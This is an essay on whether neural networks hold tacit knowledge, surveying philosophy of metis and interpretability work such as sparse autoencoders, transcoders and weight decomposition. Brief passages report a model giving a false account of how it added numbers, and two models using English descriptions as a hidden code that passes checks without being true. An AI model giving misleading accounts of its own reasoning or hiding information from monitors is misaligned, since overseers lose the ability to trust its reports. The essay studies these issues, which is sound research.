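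The researchers also asked the model how it had got its answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. But when they traced how it computed the sum in this conversation, they found the same parallel routes as before. The explanation probably didn't match the computation because the model learned to explain addition from explanations people had written, but learned to add separately, through training that kept whatever gave the right answer.

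An outside observer can even say why the model needs the lookup step. A feature of this kind adds up one contribution from each of the two numbers and becomes active if the total is positive. Write u for the contribution of the first number and v for that of the second. A feature that detected "the sum is 5" directly would need positive totals for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3. But

[u(1) + v(4)] + [u(2) + v(3)] = [u(1) + v(3)] + [u(2) + v(4)]

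If both totals on the left are positive, at least one on the right must be too, so the feature would also become active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which is 5. The model therefore needs an intermediate step, which the lookup features provide.

The model's way of adding is tacit in the first sense but mostly not in the second. The model also lacks the physician's awareness that he could not explain his skill. Two-digit addition is an easy case, because everyone agrees on the right answers and the researchers could plot every sum. Still, it shows that a network's inability to describe a skill is poor evidence that the skill can't be described.

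### Does the network know a rule or only behave as if it did?

One might object that a model has no tacit knowledge of addition and that its outputs merely match the right answers. The philosopher Martin Davies addressed this problem in 1990 by seeking a middle position between a system that looks up a written rule in a database and one whose behaviour just happens to fit the rule. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, explains why fitting a rule is too weak a test of tacit knowledge. A network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs may fit both a rule about ear shape and one about pupil shape, and we may not be able to tell from its answers which rule, if either, guides it.

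Davies set three conditions for tacit knowledge of a rule. The first, semantic description, is that the system's inputs and outputs must mean something. Sentences about the Eiffel Tower and the answer "Paris" easily meet it. The second and most important, causal systematicity, is that when a group of inputs and outputs share a pattern of meaning, one mechanism inside the system must be responsible for all of them. A network that had memorised each sentence about the Eiffel Tower separately would fail this condition, even if it always answered correctly. The third is syntactic structure, which here refers to physical properties rather than grammar. The inputs in such a group must share a physical property that sends them all to that mechanism.

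Davies thought that neural networks with distributed representations fail the third condition. He relied on what the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky had called the "dimension shift" in 1988. A symbolic program uses the same symbol for coffee everywhere, but in a network the pattern of activity for coffee differs somewhat between "a cup of coffee" and "drinking coffee". There may therefore be no single pattern that all inputs about coffee share, and without one, nothing guarantees that the same mechanism processes them all. Smolensky also held that each unit in an intuitive system depends on all the others, so he expected that symbols could not describe such a system completely.

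Budding replies that Davies asked for too much. Language models turn each word into a list of numbers, its embedding, and words with similar meanings get similar lists. She proposes that inputs with similar meanings need only lie close together, because a network can then process them in similar ways. This looks like a large concession, since nearness comes in degrees and two inputs can be close together and still set off different processes. The account of features as directions answers Davies better. Two patterns of activity can differ as wholes and still have the same component along one direction, which later neurons can respond to, so if coffee has its own direction, the two phrases share a physical property after all.

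Budding cites experiments by Meng and colleagues (2022) as evidence that models meet the second condition. They corrupted a model's activations until it no longer gave the right answer to a factual prompt, then restored them piece by piece to see which ones brought the answer back. The most important activations were in certain middle layers. They then edited the weights there so that the model located the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edit mostly left unrelated facts alone and usually carried over to paraphrases, as one would expect if a single mechanism handled every phrasing of the fact.

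She notes that some edits failed to carry over and some changed other facts, perhaps because superposition makes the same neurons serve several purposes. Hase and colleagues (2023) found that edits at other locations worked about as well, so the tracing method may not show where a fact is stored. This casts more doubt on whether the mechanism has been found than on whether one exists.

The addition case fits Davies's second condition more neatly, because one component does the same job in very different settings. The lookup feature for 6 and 9 is active on bare sums, but also on a table of astronomical observations, where a measurement that began at minute 6 would last about 39 minutes and end at minute 45. It is also active on a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model has to work out the year (1959 plus 36, or 1995). When the researchers replaced this feature with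 the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

So models probably can have tacit knowledge in Davies's sense, but that is a weaker result than it may sound to a reader of Scott. Such knowledge can be as easy to state as the Eiffel Tower's location, because Davies's conditions concern whether a rule inside the system has a causal role and leave open whether anyone can state it. Budding herself distinguishes these two questions. A rule that people can find only with special tools is tacit in that an observer can't readily see it, but explicit in principle because somebody can interpret it. A structure that guides behaviour but can't be described in meaningful terms would be tacit in a much stronger sense. All of Budding's evidence is of the weaker kind, and it almost has to be, since an experimenter who confirms that a structure stands for a rule has to state the rule.

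### Knowledge that belongs to a group

An older argument holds that the most important tacit knowledge does not exist in an extractable form, either in a person's head or in a machine. In 1972 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that artificial intelligence built on symbolic rules would fail because skilled people rely on bodily know-how suited to their situation. The failure of rule-based programs to match experts largely supports him. Neural networks do not run on written rules, so his objection to such rules does not apply to them. But his point about having a body and a situation still applies to a model that has learned about bicycles only from text.

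The sociologist Harry Collins divides tacit knowledge into three kinds. One of these, relational tacit knowledge, is tacit only because of how people happen to deal with one another. They could write it down, but they keep it secret or have not yet seen the need. *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) gives the example of an early gas laser. Scientists who built one from the circuit diagram naturally put its heavy capacitor on the bench, and the laser did not work. Those who had spent time with a successful group copied its habit of mounting the capacitor upside down in a frame just above the electrode. This kept the connecting lead short, which gave it the low inductance the laser needed. People could follow the habit without knowing the reason, which became common knowledge only later.

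Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the body. A cyclist cannot state the rule he uses to balance, but a physicist can, and engineers can build a machine that balances. Collective tacit knowledge is the kind Collins thinks machines cannot acquire in the foreseeable future. A society or a community of experts holds it, and newcomers pick it up by living in that group.

Collins's best evidence comes from gravitational-wave physics. He sent a small group of specialists a paper by a physics professor who rejected the accepted design of their detectors. The paper looked respectable, and one specialist said, "This man knows how to write a scientific paper." But they recognised it as fringe work and decided not to pursue it. Their reasons included its style, its unfamiliar author and journal, and a pattern of authors citing one another. Collins and Thorne argue that scientists learn to make such judgements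 mostly by talking in small closed groups, and that language models "cannot or do not currently" have access to this talk. They accept that a model might arrive at similar criteria from written sources, but think physicists would not trust it, because a statistical measure of what is usual would also exclude every radical new idea.

They tested the general point in April 2025 with a variation on the Monty Hall problem. In the original, a contestant picks one of three boxes. One box hides a car and the other two hide goats. The host opens another box to reveal a goat and offers a swap. Swapping raises the chance of winning the car from 1/3 to 2/3. In their version, the players are survivors of an apocalypse who might well prefer a goat, and sticking with the first box gives a 2/3 chance of getting a goat. All 20 language models advised swapping, and none considered that the prizes might have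 changed in value, though all ten people whose answers the researchers counted did.

The contrast is striking but not quite fair. Collins and Thorne set aside four of their 14 human replies, two because they gave no explanation and two because the writers were still arguing about the original puzzle. They had also explained the standard problem and its solution to the people beforehand, which may have prompted them to look for a twist. A later success by the models would be hard to count against their theory, because they predicted that models would soon solve the puzzle as people discussed it online. They explain in the same way why ChatGPT first failed and later passed an earlier version with glass doors. Yet Collins then invented another version, in which the goats leave droppings on their way into the boxes, and ChatGPT handled it perfectly. Collins and Thorne admit that this "remains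 a puzzle".

Their strongest claim is that models fail whenever a question is so new that nobody has written about it. Results in mathematics have since refuted this. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026) mentions a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, found with Anthropic's Fable model and announced in July 2026, and a DeepMind system that proved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems. No existing text contained those answers. Mathematics suits machines unusually well because proofs can be checked, but there is no such check for which proofs deserve anyone's time. The mathematician Terence Tao has observed that problems solved by AI often lead to fewer talks, seminars and collaborations than usual, partly because the people who prompted the model cannot answer questions about the result. This gives some support to a more modest version of the claim,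 that a correct answer does not come with a community's sense of what matters.

Even this modest version concerns what models have access to much more than the nature of networks. Collins and Thorne say that a model able to handle speech could in principle join a group of experts and learn from their conversations, provided it first had something like a physicist's structured training. They would worry about who controlled what it heard.

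### Metis that depends on a relationship

Li (2026), in *Metis AI*, makes a firmer distinction between two kinds of metis. Operational metis is familiarity with a particular system, such as knowing how one company's servers tend to fail, and machines can gradually acquire it. Constitutive metis exists only in the dealings between people, so writing it down would destroy it. For example, when a cancer doctor discusses treatment with a patient whose family disagrees, what "quality of life" means to the patient is formed during the conversation. Li contrasts the patient, who changes in response to what the doctor understands, with a harbour, whose channels are unaffected by what the pilot knows.

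This makes the harbour pilot's skill, Scott's best-known case, an example of the kind of metis that machines can learn. The same is presumably true of the skills of most of his farmers and craftsmen. Constitutive metis is not the main kind that *Seeing Like a State* describes.

Li's argument that it is permanently out of reach is also weaker than it looks. Li says a doctor's signed diagnosis and an identical one from an algorithm are different social acts, because the doctor takes responsibility. Li is right, and this is a good reason to want a doctor, but the difference lies in law and custom and involves no loss of knowledge. Li also cites IBM's Watson for Oncology, whose recommendations doctors at some centres rejected in up to half of cases. The reasons given include patients' other illnesses, drug availability and insurance limits. Most of these are missing facts, which Li elsewhere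 says AI handles well. Li's most convincing point concerns the conversation itself, since a record of what a patient wanted on Tuesday can mislead a doctor who relies on it on Friday. But the record misleads because it is out of date, which doesn't show that writing knowledge down destroys it.

Farrell's refusal to call language models techne fits the evidence better than Li's description of AI systems as "techne machines." Nobody could learn to translate by reading a list of weights, as one could by reading a manual. Li calls these systems techne because they apply learned procedures to formal inputs, but by that standard a neuron-by-neuron simulation of a brain would be techne too.

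### A preference that disappears under exact reading

The best candidate for a skill that inspection destroys comes from VaCoAl, a computer memory designed by Chuma and colleagues that is far simpler than a language model and in which anyone can inspect every operation. They conclude that the line between tacit and explicit information in VaCoAl depends on how the memory is running and on which questions one can put to it. They call information tacit if it affects the answers but no available question returns it. It is *contingently* tacit if a new kind of question would bring it out while the memory goes on running as before. It is *regime-bound* if every question that could bring it out requires running the memory in a way that removes it. The language model's method of adding was contingently tacit until researchers found a question that brought it out.

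Their example of the regime-bound kind comes from VaCoAl, a memory that spreads each record over many blocks and retrieves it by having the blocks vote. Sometimes two records collide at the same address. If the memory tolerates collisions, the affected blocks abstain, and the share of blocks that agree, c, falls slightly below 1. When the memory follows a chain of records, it multiplies these shares, so a chain of n steps gets a confidence of about cⁿ. With c at about 0.997, a chain of 56 steps should score 0.997⁵⁶, or roughly 0.85. The measured average was about 0.91, perhaps because only the stronger long chains survive.

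Chuma and colleagues ran this on a historical graph of who taught whom, with 25.5 million paths. Each step lowers confidence, so the memory ranks direct lines of descent from teacher to pupil above long detours, although nobody wrote such a rule. Leibniz ranked second. The memory can also run in an exact mode that repairs every collision. In that mode c is 1 at every step, so a chain of any length scores 1ⁿ = 1 and all chains tie. The program then falls back on dictionary order, and Leibniz drops to twentieth. Making every step exact removes the preference for direct lines, much as Polanyi's pianist may falter when he starts attending to his fingers.

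Chuma and colleagues' mathematics is correct, but it supports a narrower conclusion than the one they draw. Running the memory in exact mode removes the preference, but an engineer could leave the collisions in place, log every vote and reconstruct the ranking afterwards, and the preference would remain. They in effect concede this when they say that the designers can state the preference as a law, the formula cⁿ, even though the memory cannot return it as an answer. Similarly, the pianist may play worse when he attends to his own fingers, but filming them from across the hall does not spoil his playing.

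Chuma and colleagues are more cautious about neural networks. Deep Blue, IBM's chess program, judged positions by rules that people had written. AlphaGo relied on learned networks that scored each position without giving a reason. They suggest that if its designers had insisted on a readable rule behind every judgement, AlphaGo would have judged positions much as Deep Blue did and lost the ability to tell quickly who was ahead, which it needed to win. They offer this as an illustration and say that it might still be possible to state AlphaGo's intuitive judgements in some other way. In their example, the danger again comes from changing how the program judges positions, and analysing the judgements it already makes would not change them.

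### What could destroy a network's skill

The ability to copy a network exactly matters much more here than whether its skill came from books or from a riverbank, or how many places the skill works in. The Tigrayan farmer who arrived in a settlement camp had no earlier copy of himself to restore, and when the last person with a craft dies, the craft is usually gone. Engineers who damage a network by editing or retraining it can restore the old weights if they kept them. But users still lose the skill if a company deletes the weights, or keeps them and stops offering the older model.

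Because networks are easy to copy, engineers can also run the altered network and the original on the same tasks and measure what changed. The German foresters had no such quick comparison. But the comparison covers only the tasks that somebody thinks to test. A network could keep its scores on every standard test while getting worse at something nobody had tested, much as the timber accounts left out what the villagers lost.

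The difference between how a network does a task and how it explains doing it creates a separate risk. An inspector who asked how the network added 36 and 59 would have received a clear, conventional and false explanation. If he accepted only answers whose explanations satisfied him, he might favour networks that are good at explaining over networks that are good at the task.

Interpretability does not endanger the collective knowledge that Collins describes, or whatever is sound in Li's constitutive metis, because reading or editing the weights cannot remove what the weights do not contain. People may still lose skills by relying on machines. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, cited by Chuma and colleagues, found that experienced endoscopists detected fewer growths without AI after using it routinely for a few months. But that loss came from using AI, and would have been no smaller if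 the system had been illegible. Horning expects people to develop new local know-how too, as they learn to work around what AI systems cannot handle.

If developers train a new model under a constraint that keeps it readable, and the constraint prevents it from learning a skill, they can't recover that skill from a backup because no earlier copy had it. They could discover the loss only by also training an unconstrained model and comparing the two.

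## How much of a network's skill has been written down?

Reading a finished network destroys no skill, because it leaves the weights unchanged. But the resulting description may miss much of the skill. To find out how much, researchers build something that works only as the description says, run it in the network's place, and measure how much worse it does.

Interpretability researchers do not put it this way, but the test is like a work-to-rule strike in which the network follows only the manual. A poor result counts only against the description tested. A description that performs as well as the network has captured what the network can do, but may still be wrong about how it does it. A pocket calculator, for example, gives the same answer to 36 + 59 as Claude 3.5 Haiku but gets there by another route.

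### Addition on a dial

The most complete success involves a very small network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer model with 512 neurons to add two numbers modulo 113, that is, to give the remainder after dividing their sum by 113. They trained it on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it eventually answered nearly all the others correctly.

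It had learned to add by rotation, which is easier to follow modulo 7. Picture a dial with seven evenly spaced marks, numbered 0 to 6. To add 5 and 4, turn the hand five marks from 0 and then four more. It passes 0 and stops at 2, the remainder when 9 is divided by 7. The network stores each angle as a sine and a cosine, and combines them with a formula from school trigonometry. If w = 2π/7 is the angle between two marks, then

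cos(w(5 + 4)) = cos(5w)cos(4w) − sin(5w)sin(4w)

and a similar formula gives the sine. The network then scores every possible answer c by how close its mark is to the hand. The score is cos(w(9 − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 at c = 2.

On one dial the neighbouring answers, 1 and 3, still score 0.62. The network therefore uses several dials, on which each step moves the hand k marks instead of one, and adds up the scores cos(2πk(9 − c)/7):

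| Answer c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

Each dial has different near misses, so they cancel, while the right answer scores 1 on every dial. This cancellation matters much more with 113 marks, because the closest wrong answer on any single dial scores 0.998. The network used five dials, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

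Nanda and colleagues found these five frequencies in the weights and activations, then tested their description by substituting it for parts of the network. Replacing the activity of 433 neurons with simple formulas in sines and cosines raised the loss by 3 percent and left the accuracy unchanged. They also replaced the network's final scores with a weighted sum of the five cosines. The sum accounted for 95 percent of the variation in the scores, yet using it lowered the loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, so the 5 percent it left out had been slightly hurting performance. When they instead removed the part that the sum covered, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than guessing at random (4.73).

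The leftover had been useful earlier in training. For the first 1,400 rounds, the network memorised its training pairs. It then built the rotation method while it still had the memorised answers, which it lost only later. While it had both, the part outside the five frequencies helped on the training pairs and hurt on all the others, so whether a leftover counts as skill can depend on which pairs one tests.

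Explaining this one behaviour took a great deal of work by hand, even though the network was tiny and the researchers could check every possible input. The account also doesn't cover every network that can add. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier findings that different training settings lead to different mechanisms for the same sums. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation of how training produces such frequencies from random starting weights in a two-layer network.

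### Sparse autoencoders

Nobody has a formula for what a large language model does, so researchers usually begin by breaking its activations into features. Their standard tool has been the sparse autoencoder. They run the model on a large body of text and record the activations at one place, which gives a list of numbers, h, for each word or piece of a word. They then train a second, simpler network on these lists. Its first half, the encoder, turns h into a much longer list z in which almost every entry is zero:

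z = ReLU(Wh + b)

The second half, the decoder, has one direction D for each entry of z, and tries to rebuild h by adding up the directions of the active entries:

ĥ = z₁D₁ + z₂D₂ + …

Training adjusts the encoder and the directions to make this quantity small:

|h − ĥ|² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second pushes entries towards zero, and λ sets how strongly. Afterwards a person or a language model looks at the passages on which an entry is most active and labels it, for example as "French text". The dictionary is the set of directions.

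An autoencoder can make errors even when its dictionary is perfect. In the earlier example of three features in two neurons, suppose the dictionary contains the three true directions and the encoder reads along them. When features 1 and 2 are both on, the activations are (0.5, 0.87), but the encoder gives (½, ½, 0) and the decoder returns (0.25, 0.43), half the correct values. The code (1, 1, 0) would have reproduced the activations exactly, but the encoder misses it because it makes a single quick calculation and doesn't search for the best code.

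The penalty also makes the autoencoder understate a feature's strength. For a single feature with a true strength of 1, training minimises (1 − z)² + λz, where z is the strength the autoencoder assigns. The minimum is at z = 1 − λ/2, so if λ is 0.2, the assigned strength is 0.9. Barez and colleagues describe newer designs that avoid this error, including one that drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest entries.

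They also list faults unrelated to strength. In a poorly tuned dictionary, 10 to 50 percent of the features may never become active. A feature for words that start with S may not activate on "short" because a feature for that particular word already covers its first letter. When researchers retrain the same autoencoder from different random weights, often fewer than half of the features reappear, though the common and clear ones are more stable.

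### What GPT-4 lost

To test such a description, researchers run the model up to the chosen layer, replace the activations there with the autoencoder's reconstruction, and let the model finish. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports this test on GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, using an autoencoder with 16 million features. The loss rose to that of a model trained with 10 percent as much computation as GPT-4.

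Earlier work had used a measure that made reconstructions look better, the share of loss "recovered" compared with setting all the activations to zero. Suppose a model has a loss of 2, which rises to 12 with the activations zeroed and to 2.5 with the reconstruction. The description then recovers 95 percent of the difference. But zeroing a layer damages a model so badly that almost any reconstruction scores well by comparison, even one that raises the loss by 0.5, which is a large increase.

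The 10 percent figure can also exaggerate how much of GPT-4's skill was missing. A model's loss falls slowly as training compute grows, so a model trained with a tenth of the compute can still do most of the same things, though less well. On the other hand, the test replaced the activations at only one layer, and the model's own neurons did all the computation before and after it.

### Replacing every layer

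*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method used to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds. The method relies on transcoders. Unlike an autoencoder, which rebuilds the activations at one place in the network, a transcoder predicts the output of a block of neurons from its input, so it describes a step of the calculation. Ameisen and colleagues replaced the neurons in every layer with transcoder features but kept the original attention, the part of a language model that moves information from one word to another. They called the result a replacement model.

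Their largest replacement for an 18-layer model had 10 million features, and its most likely next token matched the original's on 50 percent of the test prompts. The rate would presumably be higher on ordinary text, because they excluded trivial prompts by testing only those that the original got right with less than 80 percent confidence. The average reconstruction error was just 11.5 percent, but errors in early layers give later layers inputs that the original would never have produced, so the errors accumulate. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the reconstruction error was 21.7 percent, even with 30 million features.

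To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add each layer's error back as a correction and hold attention fixed. The corrected version matches the original exactly only because of these corrections, so it matters how much they contribute. In the 18-layer model, features supplied about 80 percent of the input to the important steps, and 61 percent of the influence on the answer could be traced to the prompt through features alone. When the researchers altered a feature in both the corrected version and the original, the effects were similar one layer later but diverged after that.

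The averages don't show that the method failed completely in some cases. One prompt contained a request for malicious software in scrambled capital letters, and almost everything the method found in that part of the prompt was unexplained error. Another was a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The method showed that the model answered "B" because B was marked as the correct option, but not how the model identified 1945 as the right year. That step depends on attention, which the method takes as given.

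The match rate also depends heavily on the prompts. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that a replacement for a model with 0.6 billion weights chose the same token as the original 98.7 percent of the time on small sets of prompts about how AI agents use memory. A high rate on a narrow task is weak evidence about a model's other abilities, which is one reason Barez and colleagues want researchers to check the rate for each model and task.

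*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) provides a more demanding test by describing what further training added to a 7-billion-weight model that reasons step by step. The ordinary model it was trained from chose a different next token 39.2 percent of the time. Giving the ordinary model all of the reasoning model's weights except those of its neurons cut the disagreement to 28.5 percent. Adding a sparse description of how the neurons had changed cut it to between 13.6 and 9.2 percent, depending on how many features could be active. Retraining the neurons without requiring sparsity reached 8.5 percent, so the sparse description, at its best, captured nearly all of the change that this kind of retraining could reproduce. But it covers only the change, not the much larger body of skill already in the ordinary model.

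The losses are easier to see in pictures. *DifFRACT* (2026) reports replacing all 32 neuron blocks of FLUX.1, a program that makes images from text, and comparing the results on 512 prompts. The replacement kept the composition, the placement of objects and the style, but lost textures, small objects and sharp edges. A dictionary with more room for rare details might recover some of what was lost.

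### Taking the weights apart

The methods described so far work from a network's activations, but its skill is in the weights. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) instead breaks 24 tables of weights in a four-layer language model into thousands of simple pieces, each of which reads the activations along one direction and writes its result along another. The pieces add up to nearly the original weights. A second network estimates which pieces the model needs for each word.

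Under their strict standard for "not needed", switching off the unneeded pieces in any combination, wholly or partly, should not change the model's predictions. During training, one program searches for the combinations that do the most harm, and another adjusts the pieces to withstand them. This stops the method from producing narrow pieces that reproduce the right outputs on a few inputs but play no part in the real calculation. When Bushnaq and colleagues allowed up to eight times as many pieces, the number in use stayed at about 6,500 to 7,000, whereas transcoders used nearly all their extra features.

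In the main experiment, about 10,000 pieces were in use, and the model needed an average of 205 of them at each word. The last column below shows how much of the original training would have produced the same loss.

| What runs | Loss | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 2.71 | 100% |
| All the pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Needed pieces, plus random fractions of the rest | 2.84 | 27% |
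| Needed pieces only | 2.94 | 12% |
| Needed pieces only, by a stricter cut-off | 3.02 | 8% |

The 82 percent figure is the least interesting of these, because running all the pieces at once is almost the same as running the original weights. The readable description is the short list of needed pieces, and running only those reaches 8 to 12 percent. That is close to the GPT-4 result, a comparison Bushnaq and colleagues also make. They replaced nearly all of a model rather than one layer, but their model had only four layers and 67 million weights, so it isn't clear which test was harder.

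The table also shows that the pieces the method judged unnecessary lowered the loss by 0.22 when they were all running. Each may matter very little at a given word, but together they make the predictions noticeably better. The method may have misjudged some of them. It clearly had not met its own standard, since a short search for harmful combinations changed the model's predictions moderately and a search eight times as long ruined them.

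*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) describes later tests of this approach on models with 2 and 8 billion weights. In these tests, Bushnaq and colleagues' method gave more interpretable pieces when it dropped two of its requirements: that the pieces add up to the original weights, and that unneeded pieces can be switched off freely. If this holds generally, the most readable description of a network may not be the best replacement for it.

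### Descriptions in English

The addition network ran on the same formula that people could read. In large models, a second set of numbers does the computing, and the labels play no part in it. This matters because labels are often wrong or too broad. Ameisen and colleagues at first thought the lookup feature for 6 and 9 was a feature for sums ending in 5, and they discovered the mistake only because addition let them check every case. They also wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with "during" and found no single feature active on all of them, so even the label "about to write 'during'" was too general for any feature in the dictionary.

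Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, test English descriptions of activations by rebuilding the activations from them. One language model writes the description, and a second converts it back into an activation. Training brings the rebuilt activation as close as possible to the original. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains that nobody can check directly whether a description is accurate, so the quality of the reconstruction has to serve as the check.

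Accurate reconstruction is weak evidence that a natural language autoencoder's descriptions are true. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) discusses an experiment in which the first model, which describes activations in English, began by writing implausible descriptions. After training, this model and the second, which reconstructs activations from the descriptions, captured 68 percent of the variation in the activations, against 70 percent for a pair with the ordinary start. Two models can evidently use English as a code, in which a passage identifies the right activation without being true. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) reports that the models learn from Claude's summaries of the preceding text early in training, which may be why their descriptions are plausible.

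Even so, these passages can bring out knowledge that a model does not report. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test in which Qwen3-8B, an open model, was asked for the age group of a blog's author, the period of a book, or the native language of someone writing in English. Each question was worded in 32 ways. With almost every wording, the model answered more accurately from English descriptions of a few of its own activations than from the text that produced them. The physician who diagnosed syphilis was in a similar position. The model that writes the descriptions may add some guesses of its own, but it sees only the activations, so any evidence it uses must come from them.

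### Skill, noise or a faulty tool

The part of a network that a description leaves out could be skill, noise that the network would do better without, as in the addition network, or an error that the tool introduced. If it were all noise, removing it would not raise the loss. In large models, removing it raises the loss by an amount that corresponds to a great deal of training, so some of it matters.

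The leftover is also partly predictable. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tried to predict an autoencoder's error from the original activations with a simple linear formula. They could predict about half of the error itself and more than 90 percent of its size. Larger autoencoders mostly did poorly on the same passages as smaller ones. These results fit the idea that the dictionaries are missing real features, but a faulty autoencoder can also make predictable errors. For example, if it reported every feature at nine-tenths of its strength, its error would be predictable from the activations.

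Engels and colleagues suggest that the half they could not predict may be different in kind. A more careful search for the best code reduced it only very slightly, which counts against the encoder's quick choice of code, the fault in the three-feature example, as the main cause. Using the output of autoencoders at earlier layers reduced it more, so at least part of this half was information those autoencoders had already captured.

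The best evidence that the tool is at fault comes from a much cruder description. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) kept only the most active neurons in a layer, around 50, and set the rest to zero. This did badly at first on Google's Gemma 3 4B. After they trained one linear correction to the layer's output, the model's predictions came closer to the original's than with transcoders, although the reconstruction error was still much higher. Further corrections that lowered this error did not improve the predictions. Much of the original gap therefore came from the way the description was connected to the model, and some of what transcoders are trained to reproduce has no effect on what the model does.

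They also found faults in the explained part. In the later layers, more than half of all transcoder activity came from features that closely matched a single neuron. The other features varied more from one training run to the next, and their weights had moved less from their random starting values. Some of the features attributed to a network may therefore come from the transcoder instead. But transcoder features picked out the right word pair in about 76 percent of cases, while single neurons did so in almost none. Neurons were also about as easy to interpret as transcoder features only when highly active. At lower levels of activity, they still responded to unrelated things.

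Some of the leftover looks like skill. The unneeded pieces in Bushnaq and colleagues' model improved its predictions, and the original FLUX.1 model could draw the details missing from the images. But neither case shows a skill that nobody could describe. A dictionary of any fixed size has to leave out rare features, and computing time limits its size. By Barez and colleagues' figures, a full set of cross-layer transcoders for the 9-billion-weight Gemma 2 takes about 3,844 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip, and the number of weights in such a set grows roughly with the square of the number of layers.

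Researchers could separate these explanations by adding the leftover back for one kind of task at a time. If it contained a missing skill, it would help much more on some tasks than on others, whereas noise would not help on any. They could also train a network to use a mechanism they already know and see whether the tool finds all of it, as Bushnaq and colleagues say methods like theirs have done in toy models. The most informative test would be to enlarge and improve the descriptions and see whether the gap in loss keeps closing. If it levelled off at the same place for several different kinds of description, a faulty tool would be an unlikely explanation. If it levelled off for only one kind, the format might be the cause, as it is when a dictionary of straight directions has to represent a curve.

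## Is there a proof that the most valuable skill cannot be written down?

Cheng argues that descriptions of a language model, however much they improve, will never capture everything it can do, and that the part they miss is what makes the model valuable. The argument takes the form of a proof by contradiction.

Cheng argues by contradiction that no set of human-readable rules can fully explain a language model's behaviour on every input. Such a set would be equivalent to an expert system, an older kind of program that applies rules collected from human specialists. But history has shown that expert systems are strictly weaker than language models, so the rules can't cover everything the model does. Cheng concludes that the valuable capabilities are exactly those that rules can't capture, since expert systems already had the others and those were not enough.

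### What happened to expert systems

Expert systems were the leading approach to AI in the 1980s. Engineers interviewed specialists and turned their answers into if-then rules. The user supplied facts and a question, and the program recommended a decision, such as whether to grant a loan. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) describe how builders of early systems worked out what a program should do as they wrote it. They thought this suited small bodies of knowledge that seldom changed.

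The expert-systems industry fell far short of its promises. Gill (1995) reports in *Early Expert-Systems* that a market predicted to reach $4 billion was only about a tenth of that size. He traced commercial systems from a 1987 catalogue and found that most had fallen out of use by 1992, though about a third were thriving. *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* found records of 440 systems in use, some of which had cut tasks from days to minutes.

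*AI memories*, a Software Memories blog post on the history of the industry, gives several technical reasons for the failure. Large collections of rules were hard to debug and maintain, and the programs could not learn from data. Their builders also assumed that experts already had the necessary rules in their heads. That assumption matters most for Cheng's argument because it concerns how engineers obtained the rules, not what rules can express.

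It is also unclear whether expert systems are weaker at everything. *Dedicated AI Expert System vs Generative AI With Large Language Model* (Feldman, Hoffer and colleagues, 2025) tested DXplain, a diagnostic program that Massachusetts General Hospital began developing in the 1980s, on 36 difficult cases. Given all the findings, including laboratory results, DXplain put the right diagnosis among its top 25 in 72 percent of cases, against 64 percent for GPT-4 and 58 percent for Gemini 1.5. The differences were not statistically significant, and the researchers ran both language models in March 2024, so the result is weak evidence about newer ones. DXplain also needed doctors to pick out the findings in each case and translate them into its vocabulary, whereas the language models processed the case text directly. The test therefore doesn't support the claim that expert systems are "strictly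 weaker", though it doesn't show that DXplain was better.

DXplain's mistakes were also ordinary ones that a person who noticed them could correct. It missed one disease because the disease's entry lacked a particular antibody finding, and another because it gave too much weight to how long the patient had been in pain.

### Possible rules and the rules people wrote

The proof fails because it uses "expert system" in two senses. When Cheng equates a full explanation with an expert system, the term covers every possible set of readable rules, but the evidence that expert systems are weak comes only from the ones people have built.

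The physician who recognised syphilis did not know how he did it. An engineer who interviewed him would have produced rules that did worse than he did, but his colleagues found the missing rule by watching him. Researchers who study a network's activations are in the same position as those colleagues. The failure of expert systems is some evidence that rules for broad skills are hard to find, which supports Cheng's conclusion as a forecast but does not prove it.

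A network's weights, together with the instructions for using them, are already a complete description of it. The description is readable in the sense that a person can follow each step, which is simple arithmetic, and it performs exactly as well as the model because it is the model. Nobody can grasp the whole of it, but that is also true of many expert systems. DXplain, for example, contains hundreds of thousands of data points linking diseases to findings, and nobody holds them all in mind. The difficulty is therefore how long a description must be and how much of it a person can understand.

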